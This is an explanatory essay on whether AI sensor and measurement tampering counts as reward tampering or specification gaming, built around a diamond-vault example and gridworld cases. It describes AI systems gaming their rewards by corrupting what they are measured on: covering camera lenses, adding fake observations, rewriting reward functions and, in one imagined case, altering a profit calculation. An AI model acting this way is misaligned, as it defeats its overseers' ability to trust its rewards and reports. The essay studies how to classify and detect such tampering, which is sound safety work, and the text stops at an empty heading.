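# Sensor and measurement tampering: reward tampering or manipulation of the environment?

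## What a reward is computed from, and why sensors are hard to classify

Sensor tampering occurs when an AI system corrupts the readings that determine its reward, and so gets the reward without doing the task. The readings can come from a camera, an electricity meter, a suite of software tests or an auditor. Researchers in AI safety classify this behaviour in two ways. Under the first, it is reward tampering, because the system has interfered with the mechanism that provides its reward. Under the second, it is an ordinary action on the outside world, unwanted but no different in kind from shutting a door. On the second view, whoever wrote the reward is at fault.

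The usual example is an AI system that a company trains to guard a diamond in a vault. The system controls the doors, the alarms and a robot arm, and a camera points at the diamond's pedestal. Each morning a program checks the camera's image and gives the system a reward of 1 if the image shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't. One night a thief steals the diamond, and the system uses the arm to hang a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The next morning the image still shows a diamond, so the program gives a reward of 1.

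The vault comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on how to get an AI system to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check. Friedl and colleagues (2026) have since defined this problem formally. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the report, it is the thief who tapes up the photograph, and a human watching the camera feed gives the reward. Training on such cases pushes the system towards helping thieves who bring photographs, even though the system never touched the camera.

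### From the diamond to the number

The training method here is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numbers in return, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high numbers. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), calls the learner and decision-maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each step the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state. In the vault, the agent is the trained guarding system, and the environment includes the building, the thief and the diamond.

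A sensor is any device or check whose result feeds into the reward. Because the word suggests cameras and thermometers, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with "measurement", at Christiano's suggestion. One of the paper's examples is the unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the answer. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may force them to pass instead of writing code that works. The paper uses "measurement tampering" only for cases where a system purposely corrupts several measurements at once, and where the measurements are robust enough that they would not all fail together by chance. Fooling a camera, a scale and a night watchman together would meet that definition, but placing a photograph over a single camera's lens would not.

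The reward function is the program, model or person that turns the sensor's output into a number. The observed reward is the number the agent or its training algorithm receives. The intended reward is the one the designers meant to give, which is high only if the task is really done. The machine need not contain the intended reward, and the designers may never have written it down.

Several steps lie between the diamond and the number. They run as follows on a quiet night and on the night of the photograph.

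| Step | Quiet night | Night of the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| World state | Diamond on the pedestal, lens clear | Pedestal empty, photograph over the lens |
| Task-relevant feature: is the diamond in the vault? | Yes | No |
| Sensor | Working camera | The same working camera |
| Input to the reward function | Image of a diamond | Image of a diamond |
| Reward function | Pays 1 for a diamond in the image | Pays 1 for a diamond in the image |
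| Observed reward | 1 | 1 |
| Intended reward | 1 | 0 |

A task-relevant feature is a fact about the world on which success depends. The rest of the world state, such as the colour of the walls or the resting position of the arm, does not affect whether the system has succeeded.

The photograph acts between the feature and the input. The diamond's absence would ordinarily change the image, but with the photograph in place it doesn't. The camera and the reward program both still work, so an engineer who inspected them closely would find no fault in either and would have to notice the photograph to find the problem.

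Two similar cases are easier to classify. If the system had rewritten the program to return a reward of 1 for any image, almost everyone would call that interference with the reward machinery. If it had put a glass replica on the pedestal, in plain view of an untouched camera, it would seem more natural to say that it had manipulated the vault. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a research note from the Alignment Research Center, mentions both the replica and camera tampering as ways the diamond could seem to remain when it has gone. The photograph falls between these cases. If it were moved gradually from the lens to the pedestal, there would be no obvious point at which it stopped blocking the camera and became a fake diamond.

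### The textbook boundary

Reinforcement learning theory draws a boundary between the agent and its environment, but that boundary doesn't settle how to classify sensor tampering. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensing hardware, and an animal's muscles and sense organs. The calculation of reward is also outside the agent, even where it physically takes place inside the body. Sutton and Barto's reason is that this calculation defines the agent's task, and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily".

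The word "arbitrarily" matters because the guarding system cannot choose the camera's image as it chooses its next action, but it can change the image by acting on the room. Classifying something as outside the agent therefore does not mean the agent cannot affect it, since actions affect the environment. We also cannot assume the agent is ignorant of how its rewards are computed. The boundary marks only the limit of its absolute control, and Sutton and Barto note that an agent often knows quite a bit about that computation.

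The textbook therefore puts the camera, the photograph and the reward program on the same side of the line as the diamond, and in the mathematics they merge altogether. A single function describes the environment:

p(s′, r | s, a)

This is the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given that the agent took action a in state s. The expected reward of an action, r(s, a), is the average of the possible rewards, each weighted by its probability under p. Suppose that a thief comes every night, that honest guarding saves the diamond nine nights in ten, and that a system which relies on the photograph always loses the diamond and always satisfies the program. Then

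r(s, guard) = 0.9 and r(s, photograph) = 1.

An agent that maximises reward should hang the photograph. Under the formalism, this is a correct solution to the agent's problem, because no term in p distinguishes between reward from a diamond and reward from the photograph.

Tampering can be defined only by adding a second quantity, the intended reward r*, which is 1 when the diamond is in the vault in the morning and 0 when it isn't. Guarding still scores 0.9 on r*, and the photograph scores 0. We can now express that something went wrong as a gap between the reward the agent received and the reward the designers intended. Sutton and Barto tell designers that it is critical for rewards to indicate what they truly want, but that is advice on choosing a reward, and the equations that use the chosen reward don't represent what the designers want.

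The boundary between agent and environment can also be drawn in different places for different purposes. In one of the textbook's exercises, the reader considers whether a driver's actions are the movements of the pedals, the torque on the tyres, the twitches of the muscles, or the choice of where to drive. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, observes that one can often treat a pre-processing step as part of either the agent or the environment, and that the choice affects basic concepts, including the optimal value function (the most reward an agent can expect to collect from a given state onwards). Cropping an image in software before the agent receives it would be such a step.

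Whether the photograph counts as tampering can't depend on this boundary, because an engineer could then turn tampering into an ordinary act by redrawing a diagram. It must depend on the boundary of the reward channel, which is everything between the fact the reward is meant to track and the number received. The channel clearly ends at the number, but the dispute is over whether it begins at the pedestal, the lens or the program's input.

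### Two verdicts on one photograph

Reward hacking is the general term for earning high reward while doing something the designers did not want. Within this category, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes between exploiting a mistake in the process that computes the reward and modifying that process.

Exploiting the mistake is called specification gaming. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. The reward program works as written, and the agent does not alter it. Reward tampering means earning reward by improperly influencing the process that produces it, as when the guarding system edits its program to give a reward of 1 for every image. Everitt and Hutter describe tampering as changing the objective to match reality, when an agent would normally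 change reality to match its objective.

Environment manipulation means changing the world outside the reward channel. Any action does this, and some of these actions mislead people. For example, a system guarding a diamond might leave a lamp on in an empty office so that burglars think someone is working late. This deceives the burglars without changing anything between the diamond and the reward computed from it.

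Everitt and Hutter count the photograph as reward tampering. They divide tampering by its target, which may be the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or its input. Their example of input tampering is an agent that glues a picture in front of its camera. A reward function is useful only because its input normally varies with the state of the task. An agent that breaks this dependence makes the reward worthless, just as rewriting the reward function's code would, so it seems odd to classify the two differently.

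The opposing view is that the system manipulated its environment and thereby gamed a poor specification. The designers chose to reward images of diamonds. The camera recorded what was in front of it, the program scored the image by its usual rule, and the system found an easy way to produce the images that earned reward. On this view, calling the behavior tampering blames the system for its designers' mistake.

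Everitt and Hutter grant the fact that supports the opposing classification. A camera with a picture in front of it still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the full state of the world has not changed. They answer that its relation to the task-relevant features has changed, and that the change goes beyond the range the designers intended. They need that last condition because harmless acts also change the relation. A robot that turns its head, for example, alters what its camera reveals about the task. But the intended range depends on the designers and cannot be determined by examining the camera. Everitt and Hutter also describe input tampering as a specific variety of gaming, so the picture falls into both categories even in a work that sets out to keep them apart. Roger and colleagues accept either classification of the diamond case, depending on whether the designers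 promised reward for a diamond or for the appearance of one.

### Who has to decide

To the owner of the diamond the label makes no difference. It starts to matter when somebody has to act on it.

Someone designing an evaluation must decide in advance which behaviour counts as tampering. If she counts only edits to the reward program, she will miss a system that hangs photographs, but if she counts every act that misleads anybody, she will include the lamp in the empty office. An incident analyst who finds a covered lens and a missing diamond has to work out whether the lens was covered by the system, the thief, or a poster that slid down the wall. Everitt and Hutter use the source of a change to distinguish reward tampering from an accident or a legitimate correction by the user. Someone choosing a safeguard has to know what needs protecting, since a lock on the reward program would not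 have prevented the use of the photograph.

Three tests can replace intuition here. The outcome test compares the intended reward with the observed one to see whether the system collected a reward that the designers would knowingly have refused. The mechanism test traces the chain from the world to the reward value to find the link that changed. The incentive test checks whether the change helped the agent get reward. For example, a cleaning robot that drapes a dust sheet over the vault's camera has blocked a sensor, but it gains nothing if its reward depends only on the state of the floor.

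## State the intended reward and compare it with the observed one

The outcome test compares the intended reward with the observed reward, but the training logs contain only the observed one. The designers therefore first need to write down the intended reward by completing the sentence "the system earns a reward of 1 if". In the vault case, a few words in their sentence determine which label the photograph gets.

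### The same photograph under two written rewards

Roger and colleagues set out this dependence in a glossary at the end of their paper. When an AI system does something bad and still receives a high reward, they ask what the reward on paper would have been. They count the behavior as specification gaming if that reward would also have been high, and as reward tampering if it would have been low.

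Suppose the vault's designers drafted two reward rules. The diamond rule gives a reward of 1 if a diamond is in the vault in the morning. The image rule gives a reward of 1 if the morning image shows a diamond. A system that hangs the photograph after a theft earns a reward of 1 under the image rule. This is specification gaming, because the system has exploited the gap between a diamond and the appearance of one. Under the diamond rule, the system should get 0 but gets 1 because it has corrupted the input to the program that computes the reward, which is reward tampering.

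The arm, the photograph, the program and the owner's loss are the same under both verdicts, so an investigator with complete footage and all the source code still couldn't choose a label without the designers' statement of the intended reward. Similarly, footage of an employee driving the company van home can't establish whether they stole it, because that depends on their contract.

In their introduction, Roger and colleagues call measurement tampering a type of specification gaming, without conditions. They have in mind developers who can't observe the outcome they want and so reward something measurable, such as whether a function passes its test cases or how long people stay on a website. A developer who does that knowingly has more or less adopted the image rule. The glossary is still the better guide, because a developer can measure one thing while telling everyone the reward is for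 another.

### Gaming and tampering in Everitt and Hutter

The same ambiguity explains how Everitt and Hutter could distinguish gaming from reward tampering and still classify the photograph as both. They distinguish the two on the grounds that gaming leaves the agent's objective unchanged, so the photograph can't be both if the words keep one meaning throughout.

The word that shifts is probably "objective". In their model, the reward comes from two functions in a row. An observation function O turns the state of the world, s, into an input, and the reward function R turns the input into a number:

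r = R(O(s))

The photograph doesn't change R. If an engineer gives the program an image of an empty pedestal, it still returns 0. So if the objective is R, the system has only gamed it. But the photograph changes the combined function from the vault to the number, because an empty pedestal used to produce 0 and now produces 1. If the objective is the combined function, the system has tampered with it. Everitt and Hutter don't say which function they mean. One of their descriptions of tampering, in which an agent changes its objective so that every state counts as a goal state, fits the combined function well.

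The two drafts are the image rule, which assigns a reward to each image, as R does, and the diamond rule, which assigns a reward to each state of the vault.

One of their hypothetical examples of input tampering is harder to classify. A self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. This sounds like gaming because the car exploits an existing fault without altering the receiver. Under the glossary, though, the classification still depends only on the reward the designers wrote down. The car has tampered if they wrote that it earns its reward for arriving, but it has gamed the reward if they wrote that it earns it when the receiver reports arrival.

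### Watering tomatoes with a bucket

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small simulation whose code defines both an intended reward and an observed one. In this gridworld, a board of square cells, the agent moves one cell at a time and waters tomato plants by walking onto their cells. At each step, every watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out, and the agent earns reward for the number of tomatoes that appear to be watered.

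The board also has a bucket cell, which works like a bucket over the agent's head. While the agent is in it, every tomato looks watered to the agent, but the plants keep drying. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. If all the tomatoes start out watered and the agent spends all 100 steps in the bucket, each plant has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of still being watered at the end. The agent collects the maximum reward at every step regardless.

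Leike and colleagues keep a second score, the performance function, which counts the tomatoes that are actually watered and is hidden from the agent. They call an environment a specification problem when this score differs from the reward, and a robustness problem when the two are identical. They trained two standard learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, across their set of environments. With some tuning, both agents learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but both did poorly on the hidden score in the specification problems. They expected this result because neither algorithm has a mechanism for handling such problems.

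"AI Safety Gridworlds" labels the bucket "reward gaming" and groups it with a boat race in which the agent steps back and forth over one arrow tile, earning 3 points each time, instead of sailing round the track. The paper says the tomatoes illustrate a slightly different form of gaming, because the agent modifies its own observation. Everitt and Hutter would classify the bucket as input tampering. Both works identify their problem with the "delusion box" that Ring and Orseau described in 2011. Tom Everitt co-wrote both works, which appeared within two years of each other and use different labels for the same behaviour.

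Writing down the reward removes most of the conflict between the labels "gaming" and "tampering". In the gridworld, the designers wrote a reward for tomatoes that look watered, which is a form of the image rule, so "gaming" is correct by Roger and colleagues' glossary. If they had written that the agent earns reward for watered tomatoes and then computed that reward from a corruptible observation, the same code would have been a case of tampering.

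Leike and colleagues also ask whether the task is fair, since the agent would have to know that the bucket is a cheat and not an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. An agent that has only its observed rewards to go by can't tell the difference, because the sprinkler and the bucket both make all the tomatoes look watered. Only the hidden score differs, rising with the sprinkler and falling with the bucket.

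### The outcome test as a formula

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, turned this comparison into a general model. They start from an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with states, actions and rewards between 0 and 1. They mark the true reward with a dot and the observed reward with a hat, and they add a corruption function C that turns one into the other:

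R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The observed reward in state s is the result of applying C to the true reward in s. In most states, C returns the true reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. For the shower state, C turns every true reward into 1.

The model covers a wide range of failures, including a boat in a racing game that circles a lagoon, repeatedly hits the same targets and loses every race. The observed reward on that loop is high, and the true reward is 0. The model also fits an intelligent agent that hijacks its reward channel and gives itself the maximum. Most people would call the boat gaming and the hijacking tampering, while the shower looks more like a lucky accident. Everitt and colleagues set out to unify such errors, so their formula doesn't distinguish between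 them. A gap between Ṙ and R̂ shows that the reward was wrong, but an analyst needs other facts to determine how.

Researchers still use the comparison in this form. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studies whether a model's written reasoning reveals that it is cheating. Each task has a statement of intent, a true reward that implements it correctly, and a misspecified reward that favours something else. An output counts as reward hacking if its misspecified reward is higher than its true reward. The researchers can apply this rule to every output because they have both reward functions. They train one model on each function.

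Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that has only its observed rewards can't reliably learn the true reward without some assumption about what corruption can look like. They measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for the world it is actually in. They show that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

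The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Suppose that in one world the owner wants the diamond kept and the camera is accurate. In its mirror image, the owner wants the vault empty and the corruption function reverses the true reward, so a kept diamond still leads to an observed 1. Every action produces the same observed rewards in both worlds, so the agent cannot tell which world it is in. The true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per night, so an agent that earns 27 points of true reward over 30 nights in one world earns 3 in the other.

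The theorem relies on the very strong assumption that every conceivable true reward and every conceivable corruption is possible. Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because under this assumption the observed reward has effectively no connection to the true one. For their positive results, they assume limited corruption. The designers guarantee that some states are safe, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory, and at most a fixed number of the remaining states are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that the observed reward is always close to the true one, but rejected this because it is false in all their examples. A corrupt state can have a very high observed reward and a true reward of 0. They also show that, even with limited corruption and an easy environment, an agent that reasons carefully about which rewards might be corrupt can do almost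 as badly as possible.

An incident analyst therefore has to determine the intended reward from a source outside the reward log. At the vault, somebody has to open the door and look. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives engineers a practical version of the same advice, which is to log real task metrics separately from the training reward.

### Four cases in the vault

Once both drafts are written down and someone is available to open the door, a small table is enough for the outcome test. In the table, "covered" means that a photograph of the diamond hangs over the lens.

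| Diamond | Lens | Observed reward | Reward due under the diamond rule | Reward due under the image rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Clear | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Present | Covered | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absent | Clear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absent | Covered | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The observed reward differs from the reward on paper only under the diamond rule, and only when the diamond is gone and the lens is covered. Under the image rule, the observed reward is correct in every row. The company may still be angry, but the fault lies with whoever drafted the rule and failed to express what the company wanted.

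Somebody could also intend the image rule as written. If a film crew needs a diamond to appear on a security monitor for one shot, putting a photograph over the lens gives them what they want, so it isn't gaming. The outcome test has to compare the result with what somebody wanted.

The test also flags systems that haven't tampered with anything. If the thief hangs the photograph, the observed reward is 1 and the intended reward is 0, just as when the system hangs it. A dirty lens can produce the same numbers if the program mistakes a bright smear for a diamond after the real one has gone. The flag is useful in both cases, because the reward is wrong and training on it will teach the system something the owner doesn't want, but the flag isn't evidence that the system did anything.

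Dirt can also hide a diamond that is still there, making the observed reward 0 when the intended reward is 1. An analyst who looks for any mismatch will flag this case too, but one who flags only rewards that are too high, as in the study of written reasoning, will not. Leaving it out seems right for this purpose, since a system gains nothing from dirt that lowers its reward, and the incentive test covers whether the system gains.

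The more serious failure is in the row where the diamond is present and the lens is covered. Both rewards are 1, so the test finds nothing, although the camera can no longer detect a theft. Suppose, as before, that a thief comes every night and honest guarding saves the diamond nine nights in ten. If the system guards honestly but also keeps a photograph over the lens as insurance, its observed reward is 1 every night and its intended reward averages 0.9. The outcome test flags only one night in ten, although the photograph is up every night.

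Whether the formula in Everitt and colleagues can represent this case depends on how one reads C. They say that in an uncorrupted state C returns every possible reward unchanged. With the photograph up, C would turn a true reward of 0 into 1, so the state counts as corrupt even while the diamond is safe. But they add in a footnote that one could equivalently leave C implicit, as the difference between the true and the observed reward. That difference is zero on a night when the diamond is safe, so the model would show no corruption. The two versions are not equivalent here, because only the first covers what would have happened if the diamond had gone.

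Roger and colleagues encountered the same case when they built their benchmark. They excluded from their validation data any example in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. They did this because detecting either diamonds or tampering can remove a system's incentive to tamper, and the two kinds of detector would disagree on these examples.

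### When nobody wrote the reward down

All of this assumes that the reward is written as a formula. Often it isn't, because designers use a human rater or a learned model to judge the results so that they don't have to write one.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, retells a well-known example from 2017. Researchers wanted a simulated robot to grasp objects with its claw. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that came closer to the goal, and the algorithm inferred a reward from those choices. The person saw only one camera angle, and the robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping something it hadn't touched.

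There are at least three candidates for the reward on paper here, and they give different verdicts:

- If it is the goal the researchers had in mind, that the claw grasps the object, then the robot earned a reward it wasn't due, and this is tampering.
- If it is the rater's choice between clips, the robot has gamed the raters, since they really did prefer those clips.
- If it is the output of the learned reward model, the robot has again gamed its reward, and so has any other system that leaves the model alone. Only a change to the model itself could count as tampering.

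The closer the stated intended reward is to the final computed number, the fewer things can count as tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes learned rewards in a way that leans towards classifying such cases as gaming. Once developers have built human feedback into a reward function, a program computes the reward from observations of the environment. In standard theory, the agent can then raise its reward only by changing the state of that environment. On that description, moving a claw in front of a camera and picking something up are equally ordinary ways to earn reward.

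The researchers' goal is the most sensible choice of intended reward for the claw. A rater who had also seen the scene from the side would not have picked those clips. The team treated the behaviour as a fault and fixed it by adding visual cues that helped the raters judge depth. So when there is no written reward, we can ask whether the people who gave the reward would still have given it if they had known the facts.

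Rater instructions and task descriptions written before the incident are good evidence of the intended reward. Later recollections are much weaker evidence, because by then people know which answer would be embarrassing. Sometimes there is no intended reward for a particular case. For example, a company may ask raters to pick the more helpful of two replies without anyone having decided whether a comforting falsehood counts as helpful. The analyst can then only report both verdicts and state which version of the intended reward each one depends on.

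Mathematical notation can hide this problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the reward used in training. For the photograph over the empty pedestal, the gap is 0 − 1 = −1. But the survey defines the true objective as unobserved, and writing a symbol for it doesn't give it a value. Leike and colleagues could write a performance function because they had built the whole simulated tomato environment. Outside a simulation, they say, that function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants, and neither the designer nor the agent can access it.

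### Where recent taxonomies put corrupted sensors

Surveys and textbooks from 2025 and 2026 classify reward hacking in several ways. They place a corrupted sensor in different categories, and none of the classifications below is based on the reward as written.

The sharpest disagreement is over tricks like the claw, which two works published four months apart classify differently. Dharna and colleagues broadly separate flawed reward signals, generally fixed by changing what earns reward, from environments with too few constraints, usually fixed by changing the environment. They put the claw under flawed rewards. Wang and colleagues sort hacks into four levels by what the system exploits: surface features of an answer, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, and the environment. They put "camera-angle hacks", which are much the same trick as the claw, at the environment level, together with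 rewritten tests and reward tampering.

Dharna and colleagues admit that their boundary is "necessarily fuzzy", and their own example shows this. The remedy for the claw was to add visual cues to the scene, which changes the environment and so, by their rule of thumb, would put the claw in the other category. Wang and colleagues' vocabulary is similarly unclear. Their introduction uses reward tampering as one of several synonyms or near-synonyms for reward hacking in general, while their table lists it as one item within the environment level.

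*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) divides reward hacking into six categories, including specification gaming, reward tampering and wireheading, here meaning that an agent modifies its own reward processing. None is about sensors. The photograph could be specification gaming, since it satisfies a literal rule and defeats its purpose. It could also be reward tampering, which the paper defines as direct interference with reward mechanisms, if a camera counts as part of the mechanism. The paper also uses "specification gaming" as a synonym for reward hacking, a few lines before listing it as one category.

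Two other works do not address the question. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* classifies a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task simply as reward hacking, alongside a language model that writes long explanations because its reward model scores longer ones higher. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what models learn to do during training and "specification gaming" for what they do after deployment. By that standard, the photograph would be reward hacking until the company put the guarding system into service, and specification gaming afterwards.

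*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, is the most useful of these for counting incidents. It separates exploitation of learned rewards, exploitation of test suites, and manipulation of the environment in which code runs, and warns against pooling them into one rate. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. Such figures, including headline rates of "tampering", mean little unless the reader knows which acts the researchers counted and whether the model could inspect the tests. Comparing two of them also requires knowing what each team stated as its intended reward.

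### How much a written reward settles

A reviewer on an online forum liked the benchmarks overall but complained that the distinctions between measurement tampering, specification gaming and reward tampering felt "too slippery". The reviewer was objecting to a glossary passage in which Roger and colleagues say that measurement tampering can be either specification gaming or reward tampering, depending on how precisely the developers define the reward. The reviewer asked what distinguishes measurement tampering from other kinds of specification gaming if it can be one of them.

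Writing down the intended reward before training answers part of the complaint. Two analysts who have the same dated statement of that reward, and who agree about whether the diamond is in the vault, should label the photograph the same way. Most of the inconsistency in the labels arose because people used the same word for a rule about images and a rule about diamonds.

Designers write the statement of the intended reward, and they can word it badly or to suit themselves. A company that had to report every case of reward tampering could write all its rewards as rules about sensor readings. It would then have nothing to report unless a system altered the reward function itself, even though its vaults would be no safer. An evaluator who relies on the stated reward should therefore check that it describes something the company would want even if it had no sensors.

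A written reward also doesn't help answer the reviewer's question. Under the image rule, the photograph gets the same label as the boat in the lagoon. But the boat really hit its targets and the game counted them correctly, while the photograph made the image stop depending on the diamond. Roger and colleagues would add that measurement tampering must be purposeful. The written reward doesn't capture either difference, because both cases score well on it. To tell them apart, an analyst has to trace the path from the diamond to the number and find out what the system changed along the way.

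## Find which link between world and reward was changed

To apply the mechanism test, an engineer traces the chain from the diamond to the number and looks for the step that has changed. In the vault, she asks whether the morning image would have been different if the diamond had been gone. The test can therefore detect a photograph covering the lens even when nobody has stolen the diamond, a case the outcome test misses.

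### A parameter for the sensor

The formula r = R(O(s)) contains a single fixed observation function, so it can't represent a change in the sensor. In a later version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter give the function a parameter that can vary over time:

O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- t is the time step. In the vault, one step could be one night.
- S_t is the state of the world at step t. It includes the task-relevant features, such as whether the diamond is in the vault.
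- O_t is the observation that reaches the reward function, such as the morning image.
- Θ^O_t (a capital theta) describes how the task-relevant features relate to the observation at step t. It could have one value for a clear lens and another for a covered one.
- O is the fixed rule that works out the observation from the state and the parameter.

The reward function has a parameter of its own, Θ^R_t, and in the simplest case the reward is

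R_t = R(O_t; Θ^R_t)

An agent can therefore affect its reward through S_t, Θ^O_t or Θ^R_t. Locking the vault door changes S_t, hanging a photograph over the lens changes Θ^O_t, and rewriting the reward program changes Θ^R_t. Everitt and Hutter say input tampering occurs when the agent influences Θ^O_t to take a value outside its intended range.

The agent must have caused the change, so the definition excludes a photograph that the thief hung. The new value must also be one the designers didn't intend, which excludes ordinary camera movements. But the definition doesn't require a higher reward. A system that covers the lens while the diamond is safe has tampered with its input, even though its reward didn't increase.

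### Fake diamonds on a grid

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the definition with a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The agent sees only four tiles, above it and to its right, and the reward function takes the same four as input. The reward depends on how many diamonds appeared in the most recent view of a goal area.

Two special tiles on the board control Θ^O_t. When the agent visits one, a fake diamond appears on one of the four tiles in its view, and the other adds a fake rock in the same way. The fakes move with the agent, and Everitt and Hutter compare them to little pictures taped to parts of the camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

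The board holds one real diamond. The honest solution is to step up once and right once, which pushes the diamond into the goal area, and then stop. For the comparison below, we assume that the goal area is two tiles by two, which fits this route, and that it fills the agent's view when the agent stands beside it. We also assume that a tile shows at most one diamond and that each observed diamond earns a reward of 1.

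| What the agent does before it looks at the goal area | Real diamonds there | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the real diamond in | 1 | 1 |
| Adds one fake diamond | 0 | 1 |
| Adds four fake diamonds | 0 | 4 |
| Pushes the real diamond in and adds four fakes | 1 | 4 |
| Adds four fakes, then tries to add a fifth | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises reward will add four fakes and go to look at the goal area. It collects a reward of 40 over ten steps there, while an honest agent collects 10. Anyone who knows the board holds only one diamond should be suspicious of a reward of 4 per step. A single fake is harder to spot because it produces the same reward as honest work.

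A companion example uses almost the same board to show reward-function tampering. Here the special tiles control two numbers, each either +1 or −1, which set the reward for a diamond and for a rock:

R_t = Θ^R_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ^R_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, so one of each in the goal area should earn 0. If the agent changes the value for rocks to +1, one of each earns 2. The observation is still correct, since there is a rock in the goal area, but the agent has changed how the reward function scores it.

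Everitt and Hutter point out that nobody can identify reward-function tampering in a standard reinforcement learning model, where the special tiles are no different from the rest, until someone interprets part of the environment as the reward function. Likewise, the tiles that add fake diamonds alter a sensor only because the modeller says they do. An investigator therefore needs a labelled diagram of the chain from world to reward before she can ask which link changed.

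### What a picture in front of the lens changes

Under the formula, whether the photograph in the vault counts as tampering depends on those labels. A modeller who argues that a covered camera still works as it always did could write the state as "pedestal empty, photograph over the lens" and the parameter as "ordinary camera". A colleague could write the state as "pedestal empty" and the parameter as "camera with a photograph over it". Both descriptions lead to the same image and the same reward, but only the colleague's records a change in Θ^O_t, and therefore tampering.

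Everitt and Hutter settle this by defining Θ^O_t in relation to the task-relevant features instead of the full state. A footnote defines that relationship, "somewhat loosely", as the effect that intervening on such a feature at an earlier time step would have on the reward function's input. Intervening means changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. If the engineer takes the diamond out of the vault while the lens is clear, the next image shows an empty pedestal, but if she does so while the photograph is up, the next image still shows a diamond. The photograph has removed the diamond's effect on the image, even though the camera still records whatever is in front of it.

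She needs to check the image soon after the intervention. Suppose the lens is clear, but the system hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of it whenever the diamond disappears. If she removes the diamond at midnight and checks the image in the morning, she will see a diamond and might conclude that somebody had already covered the camera at midnight. Switching off the robot arm during the drill would let her test the camera separately from the system's reaction.

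With the glass replica on the pedestal, moving the real diamond in or out of the vault doesn't change the image. By the intervention test, the replica has broken the relationship too, even though nobody has touched the camera or obstructed its view. A more detailed description of the state gives a different answer. If S_t records which object stands on the pedestal, the camera turns glass into a diamond-like image as it always did, and only S_t has changed. Everitt and Hutter's definitions allow this because S_t covers the task-relevant features and anything else that Θ^O_t doesn't capture, so the boundary between the state and the sensor is partly the modeller's choice.

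An engineer can reduce the arbitrariness by also testing with an object unrelated to the task. A red ball placed on the pedestal will appear in the image beside the replica, but not if the photograph covers the lens. An obstruction that hides everything placed behind it is more naturally counted as part of the sensor, and an object that resembles the diamond as part of the scene. This is only a rule of thumb, because a photograph halfway between the lens and the pedestal would hide a ball in some positions but not in others.

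### Checking a program and checking a camera

The reward function is much easier to check than the sensor. Everitt and Hutter note that it takes a concrete string of bits as input, and anyone who has a copy can run it on whatever input they like. The engineer can run the vault's reward function on ten thousand saved images overnight, including some of an empty pedestal, and compare the results with those of the original version. The camera's input is a state of the world, so she has to remove the diamond to find out what the camera would show without it. To test the camera during a power cut with a thief in the room, she has to stage both.

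It makes sense to check the program first, since that takes almost no effort. If it correctly gives 0 for an empty pedestal, she can move on to the camera and the room.

The 2019 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper draws a similar contrast. Designers typically run the reward function as a program on a nearby computer, but they usually can't control how the world produces an observation, which tends to be a very complicated process. Everitt and Hutter use this difference to explain why a remedy for tampered reward functions doesn't easily carry over to tampered inputs.

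The contrast is weaker when a person gives the reward. A human rater can't judge ten thousand clips overnight, and one who has just seen a trick may judge the next clip more suspiciously. Even a program's output can be easy to get but hard to check. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) imagine an AI system that runs a trading firm and subtly alters the function that calculates net profit. The firm's assets are difficult to value, so it can't tell from the figures that anything is wrong. It could find out by regularly selling everything, which might show that assets it had valued at $1 million fetch only $10. But regular sales are expensive, and the firm loses a lot of money before it realises what has happened.

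### Heads, eyes, hands and receivers

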